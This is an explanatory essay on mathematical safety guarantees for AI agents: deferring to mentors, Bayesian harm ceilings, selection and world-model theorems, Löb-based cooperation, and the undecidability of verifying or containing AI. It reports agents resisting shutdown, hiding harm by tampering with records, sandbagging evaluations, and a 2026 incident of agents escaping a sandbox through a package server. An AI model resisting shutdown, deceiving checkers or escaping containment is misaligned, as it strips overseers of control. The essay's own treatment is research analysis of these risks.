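The main theorem covers any event that has never happened before, as long as a program can recognize the event with limited computing resources. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world. For the event in question, imagine a "doomed twin" of the true world, which is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Let c be the twin's initial probability divided by w. Then the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever makes the event happen for the first time is at most

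(1 − β) / (cw)

Until the event happens, every observation fits the true world and its twin equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The agent's belief in the true world may fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its initial value is at most δ. Similarly, a gambler in a fair casino has at most a 10% chance of ever turning $1 into $10. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin almost certainly stays on the list. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers.

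Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, or even be able to describe them. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to prefer the better one.

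The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world starts with a probability of one in a million and its twin is a thousandth as probable, keeping the bound below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. The agent then has to plan for nearly every world in its set of models. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the agent watch the mentor for a long time first. They don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because the calculations are tractable only for very simple sets of models.

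The same caution can apply to models of the mentor. Suppose an agent that imitates a driver has two plausible models of what the driver would do next:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Coast | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Accelerate | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The imitator can take each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities and ask the driver the remaining 20% of the time. It asks more often when the models disagree more. If either model is right, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the driver would.

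Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied imitators that defer when their models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that never resets, with finite error bounds rather than only long-run guarantees. The imitator's models must still include the true policy of the person it copies. Unlike the pessimistic agent, it is not designed to outperform that person.

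### A ceiling on the probability of harm

Other researchers leave the agent as it is and check its proposed actions. The checker works like a safety filter, but it has to learn how the world works instead of starting with a known model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The members' average estimate of the risk of harm may be far too low, but their highest estimate can't be lower than the right one.

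Listening to every conceivable theory would block almost everything, so the checker ignores theories that have become too improbable. It lists them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. Here is an example with four theories about one action:

| Theory | Probability | Running total | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
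| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 99% | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 100% | 1% | 90% |

The average predicted chance of harm, weighted by probability, is about 3%. If α is 5%, the checker keeps A, B and C, and the ceiling is 20%. If α is 0.5%, it also keeps D, and the ceiling is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the ceiling has probability at least 1 − δ of never being below the true chance of harm, at any time and for any action. This follows from the casino rule, which implies that, with at least the same probability, belief in the true theory never falls below δ times its initial value. That belief therefore stays above α, and the theory remains on the list. If the true theory started at 1% and developers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05%. In the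 example, the checker would then have to keep D and would probably reject the action, although D is most likely false.

They tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward was too high. The checker considered 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally probable at the start, and each game lasted at most 25 turns. Over 10,000 games, a very small α led to few explosions but little reward, because the checker rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the method did slightly better or slightly worse than the simple average. The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, so it may not cover settings that permit more actions.

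The experiment also showed that a checker's overall record can hide failures on the most dangerous actions. With a large α, the ceiling was still above the true chance of harm most of the time, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, the ceiling was usually too low. Even a checker given the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every turn carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93%.

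An agent might also learn to hide harm from the checker. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. A sufficiently cautious checker keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm, the checker can use the first theory to flag the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something a computer can assign probabilities to. A practical checker would presumably use a neural network to estimate these probabilities, and the agent might find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

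### When no hypothesis is exactly right

All of these methods, except in Plaut and colleagues' work, assume that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues assume instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class and that similar situations have similar risks.

A small change to the two-button example shows why this matters. Suppose the left button is fatal and the right one is safe, except on the last day of each year, when they switch. Kosoy's learner has only its two simple hypotheses, and neither includes this exception. It delegates on an ordinary day, sees the advisor press right, and concludes that right is always safe. On December 31 it presses right without asking the advisor and destroys the machine.

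An agent that considers every computable world would include this one, which makes the premise much more plausible, but nobody can carry out the calculation. The calculation is feasible with a short list of hypotheses, but then the premise is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, belief concentrates on the theories closest to it in a statistical sense. A theory can be close in this sense because it predicts ordinary days well, and still be wrong about December 31.

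*Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt to weaken the premise. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it corresponds to a set of possible environments. The learner judges each policy by its worst result across that set.

For example, suppose that a green button always pays between 60 and 80 cents and a blue one pays between nothing and a dollar. The exact payments depend on the stock market, which is too complicated for the learner to model, so an ordinary Bayesian learner may have no correct hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian learner doesn't need an exact model. It can use the hypothesis "green pays at least 60 cents", which is true however the market behaves. If it presses green, it is sure to get at least 60 cents, though it may miss larger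 payments from the blue button.

The learner still has to find out which of its partial descriptions are true. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops regret bounds for this kind of robust learning. The natural benchmark is the best result that any policy could guarantee across the true set of environments. This is a lower standard than the best possible result in the actual environment, and if the set is very wide, the guaranteed result may be close to nothing.

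An infra-Bayesian learner reasons about sets of environments, but in a world that may contain traps it still needs a mentor or some prior knowledge about which actions are safe. If one hypothesis is that the left button is fatal and another is that the right button is fatal, with everything else unspecified, the learner can't tell which is true before its first press, and the worst case for either button is destruction.

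Most of these methods depend heavily on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a dangerous series of actions simply because it is too complicated to stumble upon, even if they could not recognize it as dangerous. This is a reason to prefer a mentor who chooses the actions over one who only approves or vetoes what the agent proposes. But the more an agent's task differs from anything people have done, the less reason there is to trust even the actions a human mentor chooses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say the mentor in any high-stakes application should be almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose.

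## What follows from the fact that an agent performs well

The guarantees so far depend on how people built a system or what they put around it. Other theorems imply that any agent that does well enough on enough tasks must have a certain structure or behave in a certain way, however its developers trained it.

### Selection theorems

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) gave these results their name. Natural selection, machine-learning training and competition between firms all tend to keep whatever performs well. If every agent that performs well in some class of environments has a certain property, Wentworth expects these processes to produce agents with that property.

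His main examples are *coherence theorems*. Suppose someone will always pay a cent to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea. A shopkeeper can take three cents from this person every round, forever. Coherence theorems imply that any strategy that no other strategy beats in every situation is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Someone following such a strategy acts as if they assigned probabilities to events and a numerical value to each outcome, then chose the action with the highest average value.

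Wentworth admits that neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of these theorems quite fit real agents. DragonGod, who reviewed his post, lists three unrealistic assumptions: the agent's preferences never change, don't depend on how it reached its current situation, and rank every pair of options. Neither people nor financial markets meet these conditions, although markets are hard to exploit. DragonGod also doubts that "agent" is a good description of some powerful systems, such as language models that have only learned to predict text.

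The reviewer still considers selection theorems very promising and compares them to results about sorting. No program that sorts by comparing pairs of items can always sort five items with six comparisons, whatever computer it runs on, because six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations and five items have 120 possible orders. DragonGod hopes for safety theorems that likewise hold however someone builds an AI system.

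### Offering an agent a choice of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents able to reach enough multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent agents don't need one, because they can keep looking at the world and reacting to it. In the theorem, "world model" means a list of *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action, though people also use the term for many other things, including video generators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

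The theorem has four premises:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- The agent sees the current state and receives a goal. It never chooses at random.
- A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the door, then have it open", or a choice between several such series. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.
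- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a door opens with probability p each time a robot pushes it. Researchers who don't know p give the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open *at most* k times in the next 10 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open *more than* k times. The buttons have no other effect, so the first press shows which result the robot is aiming for.

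The researchers repeat the question with higher values of k until the robot presses green. If p is 0.7, these are the chances of success:

| k | Green: at most k openings | Blue: more than k openings | Better first press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

A perfect robot switches to green at k = 7. It would do so for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the researchers can infer from the switch roughly how often the door opens. With 1,000 pushes in the goal, the range would be only about 0.1 percentage points wide. The researchers can stop the robot after the first press, so it never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

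### How accurate the recovered model is

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. It can press green whenever green's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times blue's, and blue whenever blue's chance is at least 1 − δ times green's. If δ is 0.5 in the example above, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Let X be the number of openings in N pushes, and k* the value at which the robot first presses green. It chose green at k* and blue at k* − 1, which implies that

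P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

So k* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution of X. By a standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the mean. Combining this with the two conditions gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean of X is Np and its standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), so dividing by N gives

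|k*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

The button counts as one sub-goal and each push as two (reaching the door and getting the right result), so N pushes require a goal of depth 2N + 1.

If p is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and N is 1,000, the estimate is off by at most 1.5 percentage points. Four times as many pushes would halve the bound. Even an agent with 1% of the best possible chance of success must encode p this accurately if it maintains that level for goals with 100,000 pushes.

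The theorem is much weaker for rare events. Suppose the door opens once in 10,000 pushes, so p = 0.0001. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is more than three times p. A perfect robot presses green even at k = 0, as it would if the door never opened. An agent can therefore do very well by this standard and know nothing about some rare transitions, which may include the most dangerous ones.

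Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only has to reach goals at the next step. For example, if every action opens the door with the same probability, any choice is optimal whatever that probability is, so we can't infer it from the agent's choices.

### What the agent has to know

Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that the transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their result is still stronger than the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They point out that the older theorem counts any fixed rule for choosing actions as a model, even one that picks the same action in every state.

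They tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This version compares the probability of a run of successes with that of a run of failures. If the probability of success, p, is 0.7, for example, 10 successes in a row are less likely than 2 failures in a row but more likely than 3, which puts p between about 0.70 and 0.75. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, in percentage points, for agents with different amounts of experience.

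| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, because they did well on average. Richens and colleagues had built each agent to choose its actions using an explicit world model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works, but it is not evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

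In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. These agents need a failure rate δ below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin between green and blue, then pursued whichever came up as well as possible, would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also proves that agents that never choose at random need to be good only at goals with two alternatives, like the runs of successes and failures. For these agents, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

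Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds for agents that can't fully see their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. A robot with no time limit can wander at random until it has reached the door often enough, so it only has to get the first press right, and it may reach its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that sees nothing could then be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

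### Predicting the agent somewhere else

The recovered model describes the environment where the agent performs well, but people often need to predict what the agent will do in a different one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an observer can make such predictions from behavior alone. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to a *causal* model, which also implies what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside, and that its beliefs about the results of each action match what happens in the known environment. The observer sees the situations, actions and results but not the model.

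In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have normal blood pressure.

| Treatment | Recoveries among the 2 with normal blood pressure | Recoveries among the other 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The table shows how patients respond if their blood pressure was already normal, but not how the other three would respond after taking the drug. Anywhere from none to all of those three might recover, so the total could be from 1 to 4 out of 5 with treatment A and from 2 to 5 with treatment B. Since these ranges overlap, the system might believe either treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both fit every observation in the known environment. In one, A cures 1 patient and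 B cures 4, while in the other, A cures 4 and B cures 2.

An observer can rule out an action only if the top of its range is below the bottom of another action's. The width of each range is the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. Suppose 95 of 100 patients already have normal blood pressure, and 40 of these recover with A and 80 with B. The ranges are then 40 to 45 and 80 to 85, so the system will not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on this test without further information or assumptions.

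Knowing how the agent behaves in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, no amount of past behavior can rule out any action. Some information about the new patients may help but not be enough. In one version of the example, the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, and Bellot and colleagues' bound can't exclude either treatment, though they say it could be improved.

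The predictions also get weaker if the agent pursues something slightly different from recovery. In the original example, the system might believe that B cures as many as 40 percentage points fewer patients than A. If its own measure of success is only sure to count 90% of real recoveries, B might look as much as 64 points worse than A by that measure.

An agent's behavior gives some information about whether it believes it is doing harm. In the known environment, treatment A cures 40% of patients and treatment B cures 60%. The agent may believe that choosing B harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of patients, who would have recovered with A. Behavior gives much less information about fairness. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that past behavior never rules out perfect fairness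 in this sense, and never shows that the agent is close to it.

A world model can be recovered despite these limits, because the recovered model leaves some causal questions open. Suppose smoke and a ringing alarm always appear together in a building. A robot can predict the results of all its actions without knowing whether the smoke causes the alarm or the alarm causes the smoke. If somebody disconnected the alarm, the robot would need to know. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that still perform well after enough changes of this kind to their environment must have learned a causal model.

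### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner, Rohin Shah and colleagues proved another selection theorem in 2021. It suggests that agents with very different goals may resist being switched off.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good, or stay on and choose one of two rooms to spend the rest of its time in. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign a high, a medium and a low reward to the three outcomes. Switching off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on is best in 99% of the assignments.

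The proof uses symmetry. If switching off is best under an assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards for switching off and for room B makes staying on best. So at least as many assignments favor staying on as favor switching off. Turner and colleagues generalized this argument to many finite environments that the agent fully observes. For most reward functions in these environments, optimal policies tend to keep more options available.

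The 99% is a share of reward functions. Critics object that it isn't the probability that a real robot will refuse to switch off, because developers don't choose rewards at random. If developers give the highest reward for switching off, an optimal robot switches off, even though most other reward functions would make it stay on.

Trained policies also don't have to be optimal. Turner himself argued in 2022 that a reward is a signal that strengthens some behaviors during training, and that the trained system need not pursue the reward. If the robot never encountered the switch in training, the theorem about optimal policies doesn't show what it will do when it encounters the switch later.

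The result also changes with what the reward can depend on. Suppose the robot can still press one of two buttons after switching off. Neither button has any effect, but the reward may depend on which one it presses. Switching off then leads to two possible histories, as does staying on and choosing between two rooms, so staying on is best in only half of the possible reward assignments.

Later in 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker premise. They prove that a decision-making procedure tends to keep options open if people can redirect it by changing its target and enough of those changes lead to staying on. Their result covers some decision-makers that are far from optimal. But applying it to a real system requires showing that training can be redirected in this way, and that the developers' actual target isn't one of the exceptions. The theorem is a good reason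 to test whether an agent resists being switched off, but it is too weak to support a prediction that a particular agent will.

### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

*Logical induction*, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016, concerns good performance at a different task, assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they have been proved or disproved. A computer can work out the trillionth decimal digit of √2, but until it does, 10% seems a reasonable probability that the digit is 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it treats every logical consequence of what someone knows as already certain.

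Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be true, and each day a program sets prices between zero and one dollar, which serve as its probabilities. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the program always charges 20 cents for shares in "this digit is 7", and no fast method can predict the digits. A trader could then sell shares every day and make an average of about 10 cents on each, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 20 cents.

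Many good properties follow from this condition. The prices settle down and eventually obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before anyone could prove them. It also comes to trust its own later beliefs, which matters for agents that must reason about their successors. Wentworth counts logical induction among the results that other researchers can build on. Garrabrant and colleagues built one logical inductor as a market, and Wentworth showed that every logical inductor behaves like a market.

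These properties hold only in the limit, so the definition guarantees nothing about a logical inductor's probabilities on any particular day. If someone replaced its prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, it would still count as a logical inductor, because a trader can buy only finitely many shares in that time, each worth at most a dollar, and so can make only a limited extra profit. Hedge's bound, by contrast, limits expected regret after any number of days. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow to use, because it has to set prices against an ever-growing list of traders.

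### Showing that an agent performs well

To apply any of these theorems, researchers first have to establish that the agent performs well. For the robot and the door, this looks circular, because the failure rate δ compares the robot with the best possible agent, and calculating how well that agent would do requires the probabilities the researchers are trying to find.

Tests can still put a limit on δ. A perfect robot succeeds at least half the time on each either-or goal, because one of the two alternatives has at least a 50% chance. If tests show that a robot succeeds at least 40% of the time on every such goal, δ is at most 0.6, because no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. That is low enough for the theorem to apply. But each test involves pushing the door many times, so anyone watching could learn how often it opens by counting.

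The extraction procedure is more useful if researchers can test the agent on some goals and assume it will do equally well on others. They then face the usual limits of testing, especially if the untested goals are longer or less familiar. An agent that deliberately did badly on certain goals would also violate the premise that it performs well, and the recovered model could be wrong where the researchers most needed it. Bad performance doesn't show that an agent lacks a model, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may know a lot about its environment and still plan badly.

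Unlike many other assumptions about AI systems, the premise should become more plausible as agents improve. Richens and colleagues hope that researchers can extract world models from highly capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. This could supply the model that proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI lack. But the experiment involved only 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With goals of 1,000 pushes, an efficient search would take about 10 questions per combination, or 20,000 in all. A machine with just 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could even list the states of an office or a city.

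An accurate world model is also as useful to a harmful agent as to a helpful one. Some researchers have argued from the coherence theorems that corrigibility doesn't come naturally to agents that maximize expected utility. DragonGod calls this an "impossibility result", in scare quotes, and reports that the researcher Jessica Taylor considers it more an intuition than a theorem. *How theory can help AI safety* describes a more hopeful possibility, a training method that provably produces corrigible agents with nonzero probability. Researchers would have to add assumptions to determine that probability.

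## What can and cannot be deduced from a program's text

The theorems about competent agents treat the agent's code as unknown. Someone who has a program's complete text can sometimes deduce what it will do, even when its behavior depends on whether a proof about that behavior exists.

### Two programs that read each other

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so players who can't influence each other both defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

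In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a version of the game in which the players are programs that receive each other's source code before choosing. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect. A program also can't simply run its opponent to see what it does, because if the opponent did the same, each would have to run the other forever.

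Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, although mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation when each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof that they cooperate uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

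### Löb's theorem

A *formal system* S consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof in S is a finite text that a computer can check. Since numbers can encode texts, any system that includes ordinary arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □φ be the statement "S has a proof of φ".

Someone who trusts S will believe □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every φ. Löb's theorem is that S itself can prove this only when it can already prove φ:

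If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- If S proves a statement, S also proves that the statement is provable.
- S proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- S proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable too.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A standard construction gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now assume that S proves □φ → φ.

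1. If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable, because it is equivalent to L. "L is provable" is provable as well, so φ is provable. S can carry out this whole argument, so S proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption, S proves □L → φ.
3. This is equivalent to L, so S proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → φ, S proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code implies that if φ has a proof in S, FairBot finds it and cooperates. So S proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable in S", and by Löb's theorem S proves φ. Both programs therefore find a proof of φ and cooperate.

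The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their source code implies □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by these two implications both are true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B", so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

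The outcome depends on which proof triggers which action. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same argument two copies of it defect against each other.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point it could have gained by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. These results also hold for programs that search only through proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Such a search is far too slow to be practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

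### No program can check every program

Some programs stop, while others, such as one that keeps counting upwards, run forever. The problem of determining whether a given program will stop is called the *halting problem*, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose there were a checker that was always correct. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

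Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has it. One such property is never outputting a number above 10. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores its output and then outputs 11. The new program outputs 11 exactly when P stops, so a checker for this property would solve the halting problem.

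Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one-line proof that the clipped dosing software never outputs more than 10. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Questions about a limited run are also decidable. For example, one can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

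In any fixed, reliable proof system, however, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a computer could check any program by searching for a proof of safety and an unsafe run at the same time, because one of the searches would always succeed. No such general checker can exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies this kind of limit to the approval of AI agents. It adds that even a machine that could solve the ordinary halting problem couldn't solve the halting problem for machines like itself.

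Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show how to build a safe agent that a given certifier will fail to approve. At each step, the agent runs the certifier on the agent's own text, for a little longer than before. The agent does something dangerous if the certifier has approved it, and something harmless otherwise. A certifier that never approves a dangerous agent can't approve this one, because approval would make it dangerous. So the agent is always harmless. Nobody would build such an agent for ordinary use, and the example doesn't show that useful agents are hard to certify.

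### The logical form of a safety claim

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why attackers and defenders need such different evidence. "Program P is safe" means:

for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps causes no violation.

Logicians call this a Π₁ statement, meaning a claim about all cases, each of which a finite computation can check. Its negation, a Σ₁ statement, is that *some* x and s lead to a violation. An exploit is such a case, so a single one refutes the claim of safety, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. A passed test shows only that one input causes no violation within a given number of steps, so no finite list of passed tests establishes the claim for every input and every number of steps.

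Kang and Kim compare the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. They say both came from the same kind of system, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a mechanical check accepts or rejects each one. The attacking agents proposed programs that might break in, and the mathematical model proposed proofs. One success was enough in either case, but the sandbox's defenders needed every attack to fail. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

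Suppose a company has an AI system look for exploits in a program and declares the program safe if the system finds none within a fixed budget. Any exploit the system confirms is real, but Kang and Kim prove that this procedure labels infinitely many unsafe programs as safe. If it mislabeled only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would turn it into a general checker for safety, which cannot exist. The argument applies to every computable way of proposing attacks, including a model trained on every exploit ever written.

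The theorem doesn't imply that the search will miss an exploit in the particular program the company cares about. If a model usually finds exploits in similar programs but finds none in this one, that is inductive evidence, though not proof, that this one is safe.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. It usually relies on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation. Keeping enough distance to brake was an invariant of the filtered car. An AI system can search for a proof of safety without anyone having to trust that system, because the proof itself can be checked. The search may fail, since some safe programs have no proof of safety. Kang and Kim therefore recommend building a system so that there is a proof of its safety before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

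### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of these limits in the debate about AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It defines a control strategy as a program that stops an AI system whenever its actions would harm people and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R, given information D about the world, will cause harm.

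Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. This new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no strategy can guarantee its containment.

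CSER replied that developers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and a system that solved them would choose subroutines likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that hardly makes people unpredictable in principle. CSER granted that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

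Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricting the class of programs, as engineers do in formal verification, for example in train scheduling. But they thought that a system able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. So the disagreement is about engineering as much as mathematics. The impossibility proof shows that no method can check every program exactly, but not that a very useful AI system has to be one of the programs that people can't check.

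Alfonseca and colleagues also give an example of how hard small programs can be to analyze. A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. One with only five states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody had determined whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs longer than this. People settled all of these machines without a general method, though it took decades, and the six-state case is still open.

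*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can build infinitely many systems that provably have some property. They start with a finite set of components proven to have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Melo and colleagues particularly want systems that always stop. A neural network of fixed size always stops because each run does a fixed amount of arithmetic, but an agent program that calls a language model in a loop may not. Ending the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee, and the system then always produces an output that a filter can check.

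Today's agents are mostly moving away from such restrictions, because they write and run their own code. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools doesn't help much if one of them can run other programs, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. They also prove that no guardrail can block all the programs that behave like a given dangerous program and no others.

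This theorem doesn't apply to a guardrail that may block harmless programs. A sandbox with no network connection, for example, doesn't have to predict what any program will do, because it stops all of them from sending data out. Kang and Kim observe that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside with the claim that every way out of the sandbox passes through its monitor. That claim can be much easier to prove, because engineers choose the monitor and can keep it simple. The claim was false in July 2026, when the agents got out through a server for downloading software packages.

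### Finite computers and missing shortcuts

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem isn't strictly undecidable for them. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a checker could in principle examine them all. But a phone has billions of bits, and even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

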